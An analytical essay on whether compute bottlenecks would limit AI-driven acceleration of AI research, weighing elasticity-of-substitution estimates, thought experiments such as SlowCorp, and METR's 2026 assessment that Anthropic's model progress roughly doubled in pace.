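The most important estimate is the 0.89 in the last row. It is below 1, so on that estimate labour and raw compute are complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. Whitfill also gave this number on the forum after a commenter raised a problem with the raw-compute model. Better algorithms let a laboratory run the same experiment with fewer operations, so the cost of an experiment had fallen much faster than GPU prices. To get 0.89, Whitfill assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and adjusted the price of compute accordingly.

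A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, which is inside Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0. But the adjustment seems to cover only one side of the equation. If each operation now achieves more, a raw count also understates the companies' effective compute per employee, which is on the other side. Adjusting both sides can bring the estimate closer to 1, but should not push it below 1 if the unadjusted estimate is above 1. A rough calculation that treats every series as a steady trend gives about 1.5. This is much closer to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1 than the raw-compute estimate of 2.58, but it isn't good evidence that the two inputs are complements.

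Another objection is to the assumption that companies minimise costs. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its output 1.5 times as large, and doubling its GPUs only 1.18 times. If so, Anthropic should have been spending about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute, but the commenter thought it spent about a quarter as much. He concluded that something in the method was broken. Whitfill agreed that a fast-growing company may pay much more for an extra employee than the salary, because somebody has to find, train and manage the new person, and that bulk discounts distort the price of chips too. Both would bias σ if they changed over time. He also agreed that the model treats all labour as the same. The data come from companies that hired more people, so they don't directly show what would happen if the existing people thought ten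 times as fast.

In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier estimate if they had to pick one, and moved somewhat towards thinking that compute could be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if the raw-compute model were correct, adding training compute to it shouldn't change σ, but σ changed a great deal. This is a reasonable argument, but one would also expect such a change if errors in training compute appeared on both sides of the equation. Later papers haven't settled on either estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the work for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements labour, but leaves experiment compute out of its own model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

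Whitfill also changed his mind about how much depends on σ. In the original paper, a σ below 1 makes a software intelligence explosion very unlikely, because the number of AI workers grows while the number of experiments doesn't. A commenter objected, much as Davidson had, that better algorithms also increase the number of experiments, and that neither input has to replace the other if both keep growing quickly enough. Whitfill accepted this. The objection doesn't apply directly to near-frontier experiments, but a laboratory could make it apply by holding the capability of its largest model fixed for a while and reducing the compute needed to train it.

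### What the past decade rules out

Greenblatt makes a historical argument that doesn't use wage data. If ρ is as low as in manufacturing, labour should by now be a hard limit, because compute has grown so much faster than labour since 2012. The gap is even wider after allowing for duplicated effort, which he estimates reduces the growth in effective labour to about two orders of magnitude.

Suppose labour and compute had equal weights in the CES function in 2012 and ρ was −0.4. After eight orders of magnitude of growth in compute and three or four in labour, doubling a laboratory's compute today would speed up its progress by only about 1 per cent. No company that believed this would spend billions of dollars a year on experiments. Even at ρ = −0.2, doubling compute would add only 6 to 9 per cent. Davidson concluded from this argument that anybody who uses the simple model should put ρ above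 −0.2, but these numbers support an even higher bound.

Greenblatt also objects that any argument for a low ceiling on labour has to assume that labour and compute happen to be in balance now. If only one person, Bob, worked on AI, thinking at a tenth of normal speed but with all of today's chips, he could apply ρ = −0.4 to his own situation and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times as fast. He would be wrong, because today's companies are far more than a few times as fast as he is. A company with today's staff and an abacus in place of its GPUs could make the same mistake about the gains from more compute.

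Davidson defends that assumption. Companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and researchers constantly ask for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. Bob, by contrast, would have no use for more chips, and the staff with the abacus would have no use for more colleagues. Another commenter doubted that salaries show this, because a famous researcher also helps a company raise money, and companies will pay a lot for even a small lead over their competitors. Researchers' demand for more compute is harder to explain in other ways.

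The historical argument has a gap, as someone noted in a reply linking to Whitfill and Wu's estimates. The price of compute fell by orders of magnitude over the same period, so companies would have bought much more compute per employee even if compute and labour were fairly poor substitutes. That growth is therefore weak evidence of substitutability unless prices are taken into account. Greenblatt's second argument does account for prices. If the two inputs were complements, companies should have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, and they plainly didn't. Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58 reflects the same pattern, so Greenblatt's second argument and their estimate share their main evidence and its main weakness, the choice of unit.

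Davidson's reply, that the input to count is near-frontier experiments, depends on the same choice. He guesses that the supply of these experiments has stayed flat while labour has grown tenfold, and on those guesses a ρ of −0.4 no longer has absurd consequences. Starting again from equal weights, doubling the number of experiments today would speed up progress by about 60 per cent and doubling labour would speed it up by about 20 per cent, so both inputs would still be worth buying, as they are in reality.

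Greenblatt doubts that "near-frontier" is a meaningful category, because algorithms ultimately need to work well at the scale of some future, very capable system, and the size of today's largest run has no special connection to that scale. If researchers could learn only from tests near the current frontier, most of the past decade's discoveries, which were made on far smaller models, should be useless today. Yet laboratories still use the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that underlies current language models. Another commenter replied that old gains can remain useful while new ones take larger and larger tests to find. This seems right, and would mean that the supply of experiments matters more for finding the next improvement than for keeping previous ones.

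Davidson concedes that the strongest argument against the near-frontier version is probably a case described by Greenblatt. A company has OpenAI's resources, but its staff are aliens whose brains are ten times slower than ours, and its best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. These aliens could surely do something with extra chips, such as running every test at full size or letting a program try thousands of designs automatically. If experiments and labour were strong complements, however, they would already have more chips than they could use. A defender of the near-frontier version could still insist that the aliens would have no use for extra chips.

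### Slow companies and fast companies

The alien company is a small version of SlowCorp, from the thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland. SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp each get 10 million H100-years of compute, but they use it over very different periods:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
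| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier company | A frontier company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI workers think 50 times as fast as people. To them, a year lasts 50 years and the chips run at a fiftieth of the speed. The argument relies on the intuition that SlowCorp would be crippled. Most people can easily believe that its 800 average engineers, given one week, would waste most of their half a billion chips. It is much harder to picture what superhuman researchers would do with 50 years. Greenblatt and Lifland appeal to symmetry to extend the first judgement to the second case.

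Commenters raised several objections. One calculated that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and asked what anyone would do with that many. SlowCorp couldn't finish an ordinary frontier training run, which takes longer than a week. But the commenter thought SlowCorp would fail mainly because AI companies have built their methods around the present ratio of labour to compute. If researchers had always been this scarce, SlowCorp would have automated its routine tests and designed training runs that finish in a day. AutomatedCorp would presumably adapt to its own conditions, so the fair comparison is with an adapted SlowCorp, and the commenter had no intuition about how well that company would do. This is a good objection. An adapted SlowCorp would fall less far behind NormalCorp, and by symmetry AutomatedCorp would pull less far ahead.

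Using 50 times as many GPUs doesn't finish a training run 50 times sooner, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this, but another commenter found that most of his intuition about SlowCorp came from it. He proposed giving every company 200,000 chips for 50 years and letting SlowCorp's staff come in for one four-hour session a year. They would still have only about 200 hours to think, but would start each session with a year of results to look at. He expected this version of SlowCorp to achieve a lot more than the original, which again suggests a smaller gain from speeding up researchers.

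A thousand research groups working in parallel might also duplicate each other's work, finding the same 20 insights 50 times over. One commenter therefore expected a speed-up nearer 10 than Greenblatt's 20. Greenblatt answered that most of the advantage comes from speed and quality. Even if having 50 times as many workers helps only as much as making them about 5 times as fast, AutomatedCorp's staff also think 50 times as fast.

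Someone might also argue that a company keeps hiring until another dollar of labour is worth no more than another dollar of compute, so NormalCorp should already be near the best balance and have less to gain from extra labour than SlowCorp has to lose. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that this holds only for things a company can buy. No salary will make a researcher think 50 times as fast, and very few people are as good as the world's hundred best, so competition between employers has never pushed speed or quality to the point where more would be useless. This reply is strong for speed and quality but weaker for the number of researchers, since companies can hire more people.

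In the same comments, Davidson returned to near-frontier experiments. He asked whether researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He thinks those models were too weak for such experiments to show anything. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could settle for a final training run of about 10²⁵ operations, a thousandth of what might otherwise be possible in a few years, and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a company working ten or twenty times as fast would soon recover. Davidson found the strategy plausible. It fails only if the abilities that matter never appear in models of the smaller size.

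### What researchers say more compute is worth

People who run experiments can judge more directly how much compute helps them. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, guessed that the Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. Under Cobb–Douglas, this implies an exponent on compute of log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7, compared with Greenblatt's 0.45. If the exponents add up to 1, the exponent on labour is about 0.3, and ten times the labour would only double the pace.

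Douglas's guess fits the near-frontier version of the model surprisingly well. If ρ = −0.4 and labour has grown tenfold while the number of experiments has stayed flat, as in Davidson's reply to Greenblatt, running ten times as many experiments would make progress about 4.1 times as fast. The simple raw-compute model with the same ρ predicts a gain of a few per cent. But one off-the-cuff number can't determine both ρ and the labour weight. A CES function with a labour weight of 0.2 and ρ = −0.5 also makes progress almost five times as fast when compute grows tenfold. Under that function, tenfold labour speeds progress up by only a third, and no amount of extra labour can make it more than 1.6 times as fast. Douglas was also describing the whole programme, which presumably gains from larger training runs as well as from more experiments.

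Spending shares give similar exponents. Whitfill cites press reports that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which puts the compute share at 59 per cent. Counting all $4.5 billion that did not go to final training runs raises it to 87 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, leaving up to two thirds for compute. The commenter's view that doubling Anthropic's GPUs would add only 18 per cent implies an exponent of 0.24. Informed people therefore disagree about the exponent by a factor of three, even without considering σ.

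Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing what they achieve. That would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of human labour. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, which would be cheaper still.

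σ could be estimated from the answers by comparing the product of the two separate speed-ups with the combined speed-up. The two are equal if σ is 1, and the product is smaller if the inputs are complements. With a labour weight of 0.55 and a combined speed-up of 2, the product is 2 at σ = 1, 1.88 at σ = 0.67 and 1.78 at σ = 0.5, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. Asking about ten times as much of each input would make the differences much larger, since the product would be 10 at σ = 1 and 3.3 at σ = 0.5. But until recently no manager had any experience of a team with ten times the labour and the same chips.

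## How would a laboratory reorganise its work if labour became cheap?

A manager who suddenly had ten times the labour would have to decide how much compute to use with it and what to do with the extra hours. The CES function yields a fairly definite answer about compute, and there are now some examples from real companies of how the extra hours are used.

### The cheapest mix of labour and compute

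A laboratory gets the most research for its money when the last dollar it spends on labour adds as much progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. If the dollar of compute added more, the laboratory would do better to move money from labour to compute. For the CES function, this condition works out as:

K/L = [(1 − a)/a × w/r]^σ

Here w is the price of a unit of labour and r the price of a unit of compute. The best ratio of compute to labour is proportional to w/r raised to the power σ. So if labour becomes ten times cheaper and the price of compute stays the same, that ratio falls tenfold at σ = 1, but only about 3.2-fold at σ = 0.5. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu fitted the same equation, in logarithms, to company budgets.

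The ratio can fall without the laboratory buying fewer chips. The table shows what a laboratory would buy after a tenfold fall in the price of labour, if it had been spending equally on each input and kept its total budget the same.

| σ | Fall in compute per unit of labour | Labour bought | Compute bought | Compute's share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.8 × | 1.8 × | 91 per cent |
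| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 4.8 × | 1.5 × | 76 per cent |
| 1 | 10-fold | 10 × | 1 × | 50 per cent |
| 2.58 | 380-fold | 19.5 × | 0.05 × | 3 per cent |

At σ = 1 the laboratory keeps the same number of chips. When σ is below 1, it buys more chips, because the extra labour is of little use without more experiments. In the last row, which uses Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate, it gives up 95 per cent of its chips. A real AI company probably wouldn't do that, which is a reason to doubt that σ stays so high over a price change this large.

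### More productive staff need more chips

AI can also make the existing staff more productive without letting the company hire more people. Suppose a laboratory has H employees, and AI makes each of them u times as productive, so that L = uH. It can rent any amount of compute at price r, and each unit of progress is worth v. Under Cobb–Douglas, it should keep adding compute until the last unit is worth what it costs:

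(1 − a) × v × (uH/K)^a = r

Only u and K have changed in this equation, and they appear only in the ratio uH/K, so if u triples, K has to triple as well. With a = 0.55, staff who are three times as productive make progress 1.83 times as fast on the old chips. An extra chip is then worth 1.83 times its price, so the laboratory should keep buying until it has three times the experiment compute, which makes progress three times as fast.

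The same holds for any σ, because with constant returns the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of compute to labour. But σ affects how much the laboratory loses by not expanding. At σ = 0.5, tripling staff productivity makes progress only 1.58 times as fast if the laboratory keeps its old chips, and an extra chip is then worth about 2.5 times its price.

This differs from the table, where cheap labour lowers the ratio of compute to labour, because the table describes a laboratory that can buy labour until another hour of it is worth very little. A laboratory with a fixed staff can't do that, so better tools make it want more chips per person. Agents fall between these cases, since a company can start as many as it likes but has a limited number of people to direct them.

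The result also assumes that v stays the same however fast progress gets. If a second doubling of the pace is worth less to the company than the first, the company should buy fewer chips than the result suggests. Companies seem able to expand their compute quickly. Kwa estimates that AI compute grows about threefold a year, roughly enough to keep up with staff whose productivity triples in a year. When labour and compute grow together, their effects are hard to separate. However, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

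### When no more compute is for sale

In the short run, a company may be unable to get more chips at any reasonable price. Extra compute for experiments then has to come from training runs or from serving customers, and the laboratory should move chips between these uses until an additional chip would add the same value in each.

Suppose half the chips run experiments, the other half do everything else, and returns to extra chips diminish at the same rate in both uses. Under Cobb–Douglas, if staff become three times as productive, the best split moves from 50:50 to 75:25, which leaves half as much compute as before for training and customers. Experiments get 1.5 times as much compute instead of three times as much, and algorithmic progress becomes 2.2 times as fast instead of three times.

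A real company would probably not go that far. Customers help pay for the chips, and a better algorithm is worth little until somebody trains a model with it. Even so, the company should treat compute as more expensive than before, because until it moves any chips, each GPU-hour it rents for $2 could produce about $3.66 worth of research.

Running the agents takes chips too. If agents did all the research labour, the best split in a Cobb–Douglas model would give them a share of the research chips equal to labour's exponent, *a*, and leave the rest for experiments, however efficient the agents were. With *a* = 0.55, more than half the chips would run agents. Greenblatt guesses in the LessWrong thread that a laboratory would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on agents, which fits an exponent of one sixth or less. The 0.55 figure applies to the speed of labour, while one sixth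 is within the range Kwa uses for the amount of labour. Buying more chips for agents mostly increases the amount.

### What the extra hours could go on

In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Greenblatt asked readers to imagine junior employees who cost almost nothing, work ten times as fast as people and work around the clock. They could write software, look after experiments, debug and speed them up, interpret the results and check new experiments before launch. Davidson's list in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also includes running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping them early. AI companies already do all of this, and would do much more of it if labour were cheap. Anthropic has described several cases, but it chose them itself, so they show what is possible but may not be typical.

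Cheap labour would reduce the cost of small runs the most, proportionally. In the earlier example of a new attention layer, the ten smallest runs cost $2,250 in compute and nearly $10,000 for a week of one person's time. An agent with its own eight-GPU server costs $16 an hour, or $640 for 40 hours, so the laboratory could run about four such tests for the original price of one. The cost of a $2.2 million run would fall by less than half a per cent. It therefore makes sense to run more small tests and fewer large ones, as long as small tests predict the results of large models well enough.

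In an Anthropic project from April 2026, for example, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 per cent matched that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses in parallel, shared their findings, and reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

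If labour were cheap, a laboratory could also spend more time planning and analysing each run. If a researcher who earns $1 million a year spent 50 hours planning a $22,500 run and analysing its results, their time would cost more than the run. The same 50 hours from an agent would cost $800. Kwa says people at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He gives this as an example of barely useful work, so the value of extra analysis may fall quickly.

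Stopping bad runs early saves compute more directly. The $2.2 million run would occupy 2,000 GPUs for a little over three weeks, and an agent could monitor it the whole time for about $9,000. It is hard to tell which runs are hopeless, but stopping one a tenth of the way through would save about $2 million, so monitoring every run would pay for itself even if only one in 200 needed stopping.

Anthropic tested a similar judgement on 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been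 good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that could overrule researchers would therefore also stop a lot of good work.

Laboratories also need labour to deal with crashes. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. If even 10,000 of those jobs had each held up one GPU at $2 an hour, two more days would have wasted nearly $1 million.

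Faster low-level code is the clearest case of labour replacing compute, because code that runs twice as fast lets a laboratory do twice as many experiments on the same chips. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training code leaves much less room for improvement. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent reduced the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. But even 1 per cent of the $3 billion OpenAI spent on training compute in 2024 would be $30 million.

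Agents can also look for bugs before an experiment starts. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. The company tested the reviewer on old changes and concluded that it could have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused incidents on the claude.ai website. Bugs in experiments may be worse than these product bugs, because they can waste a whole run or make a good idea look bad.

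Finally, some work becomes worth doing for the first time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it. Developers elsewhere also seem to be choosing different tasks because of AI. In a productivity study by METR (2026), 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

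These changes would probably also affect how companies divide compute among their researchers. One commenter in the LessWrong thread expected the division to become even less equal than it is now. If agents take over the routine work, the best researchers can make good use of more experiments, and their ideas are the most worth testing.

### Would a hundredfold fall in cost bring ten times the insights?

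Greenblatt claimed only that AI could help OpenAI's researchers as much as working ten times faster would, which is different from claiming that useful insights would come ten times as fast. A commenter in the same thread at first read the stronger claim into Greenblatt's argument, but later noticed the mistake. On that first reading, a good language model costs about 1 per cent as much per hour as a software developer who knows machine learning, and many small experiments teach more than a few large ones, so the hundredfold fall in cost would produce useful insights at least ten times as fast.

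We can check the stronger claim with the CES function. A laboratory that keeps spending the same amount on labour gets a hundred times as much of it, which in the earlier table made progress 3.9 to 12.6 times as fast, depending on ρ. Ten times the insights is therefore possible only if compute is a very weak bottleneck and a hundred agents are as good as one researcher working a hundred times as fast. If ten times the workers are as good as three times the speed, a hundred times the workers are as good as nine times the speed, and progress is only about 3.3 times as fast even under Cobb–Douglas.

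Greenblatt estimated that managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each active a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year. A commenter replied that another $400,000 would rent each copy about one H100 for the 18 hours a day it spent waiting. Their remaining disagreement was over whether many unreliable researchers with one GPU each would learn more per GPU-hour than a few top researchers with tens of thousands of GPUs to themselves for months.

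Thane, another participant, thought that cheap junior labour would change little. The companies' chips already run day and night, so new experiments would have to displace others. If engineers' time were the bottleneck, the companies could have hired more engineers. In his view, the pace of research depends on senior researchers, who choose which ideas to commit to, and AI engineers can only bring them results sooner. He expected AI short of AGI to at most double the productivity of research labour.

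Greenblatt answered that most of the labour in AI research is engineering, and that companies would be delighted to have good engineers who cost almost nothing and worked ten times as fast. No company can hire people who work at that speed, so the fact that companies haven't hired more engineers is weak evidence of what such fast ones would be worth. Thane's point about busy chips is also weaker than it looks, since a chip that is repeating an experiment because of a bug is fully busy too, and cheap labour could put it to better use.

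Greenblatt had also pointed out that researchers can change what they work on. Suppose they divide their time equally between two equally promising lines of research, and AI makes work on one line 30 times as fast but doesn't help with the other. If they keep dividing their time equally, total output is 15.5 times as high. If they all move to the faster line, it is 30 times as high, at least until the good ideas there start to run out.

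### How researchers shift their own time

About eighteen months later, Anthropic reported some evidence on this kind of shift. In the second quarter of 2026, it said, its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in an earlier period, which it gives as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. The discrepancy hardly matters for the years up to 2024, when the figure was flat. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

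In July 2026 Kwa estimated what the figure implies about research output. He used the CES function again, but with code and all other research work as the two inputs, so σ here measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other and doesn't involve compute. In the Cobb–Douglas case, if coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as much research output.

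Surprisingly, the answer is nearly the same for very different values of σ:

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 × | 17 per cent | 2.75 × |
| 1 | 8.0 × | 50 per cent | 2.83 × |
| 2 | 4.8 × | 83 per cent | 2.91 × |
| 3 | 4.2 × | 95 per cent | 3.07 × |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster soon have all the code they need and spend the time they save on something else. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold increase. The two effects almost cancel out.

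The cancellation is so close partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the increase in code. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If the figure had been 50, the model would give 7.1 times the research output at σ = 1 but only 3.7 times at σ = 0.5. So the method will become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

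Kwa's model rules out σ = 0. If σ were 0, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions, and they could at most double both by spending all their time on the other work. Kwa thinks σ is probably at least 0.5, since a lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. Anthropic could help narrow the range for σ by publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

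The assumption about how much of the time coding originally took affects the estimate much more than σ does. Kwa chose one half, which was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The estimate falls to 1.9 if coding took 30 per cent of the time and rises to 4.3 if it took 70 per cent. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which gave estimates between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5, slightly above the limit that Thane had expected.

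All these figures depend on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, but AI may simply write longer programs. In METR's trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and lowers the estimate of research output to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of about two. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since.

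Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now have AI build things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. The CES function allows for some of this, because each extra line of code is worth less than the one before. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, and they may write more code just because doing it with AI is fun. Research would also have gained less if the increase came mainly from staff who build products.

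Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, agrees that a doubling of researchers' output is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, Rush says, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives only 1.6 times the research output. The objection seems fair, because neither assumption is extreme and together they remove most of the gain.

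### A growing queue of untested ideas

Scientists in other fields have also started to produce ideas faster than they can test them. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a study that included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

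The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with the study's co-leader, Mihai Codreanu. But nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery most in fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer. AI research is one of these, but he adds that such fields still face the cost of compute and large simulations.

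Anthropic likewise says that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and that human code review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A growing backlog of ideas isn't necessarily a problem, however. If a laboratory can produce ideas much more easily than it can test them, it should have many more than it can test, as long as somebody can pick out the good ones.

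The survey didn't measure how good the hypotheses waiting to be tested were, though Codreanu suspects many are worth testing. About half the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects. If AI researchers react the same way, much of their backlog will consist of small variations on designs they already use.

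## How much has AI labour sped up a real laboratory?

If a laboratory buys more chips as its staff become more productive, as the last section's model recommends, its rate of progress reflects both changes. METR faced this problem in autumn 2026, when Anthropic let it examine internal records and interview staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

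### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's news summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that nearly all earlier information of this kind came from the AI companies themselves.

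The main figure that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is "around twice", though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

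METR's estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on how the data are analysed. Other choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models are in the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added. He thinks that with only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate.

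When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the pooled figure may be misleading. The public numbers make some acceleration likely but don't establish a doubling. They also cover only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

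METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI's contribution it would be progressing only 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It also says the true acceleration could be lower than it estimates, for example if progress was unusually slow before October 2025, or higher, for example if AI is closer to automating the work than it appears.

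METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that AI systems are doing research without people. METR (2026) separately tested Claude Mythos 5.2, an early version of which also appears in the assessment. The model did substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check, but METR still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D.

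Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which one would need to separate the effects of labour and compute. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

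There are also some reasons for caution about METR's independence, most of which METR disclosed. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

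### What the companies say about their own speed

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up its research rose during 2026. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress (quoted by Kwa). The gains were mostly in engineering, with less in research judgement. In August, the company wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

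Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

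The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

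In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz. Outside forecasters had expected much less. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year.

These figures agree fairly well with METR's, but METR worked from Anthropic's own data and index, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several outside organisations monitor key figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's published counts of code, experiments and agent use are mostly evidence about labour, whereas Anthropic's and METR's estimates concern the overall pace, which also depends on how much compute Anthropic's researchers had.

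### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She uses the published finding that progress has doubled to estimate how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers.
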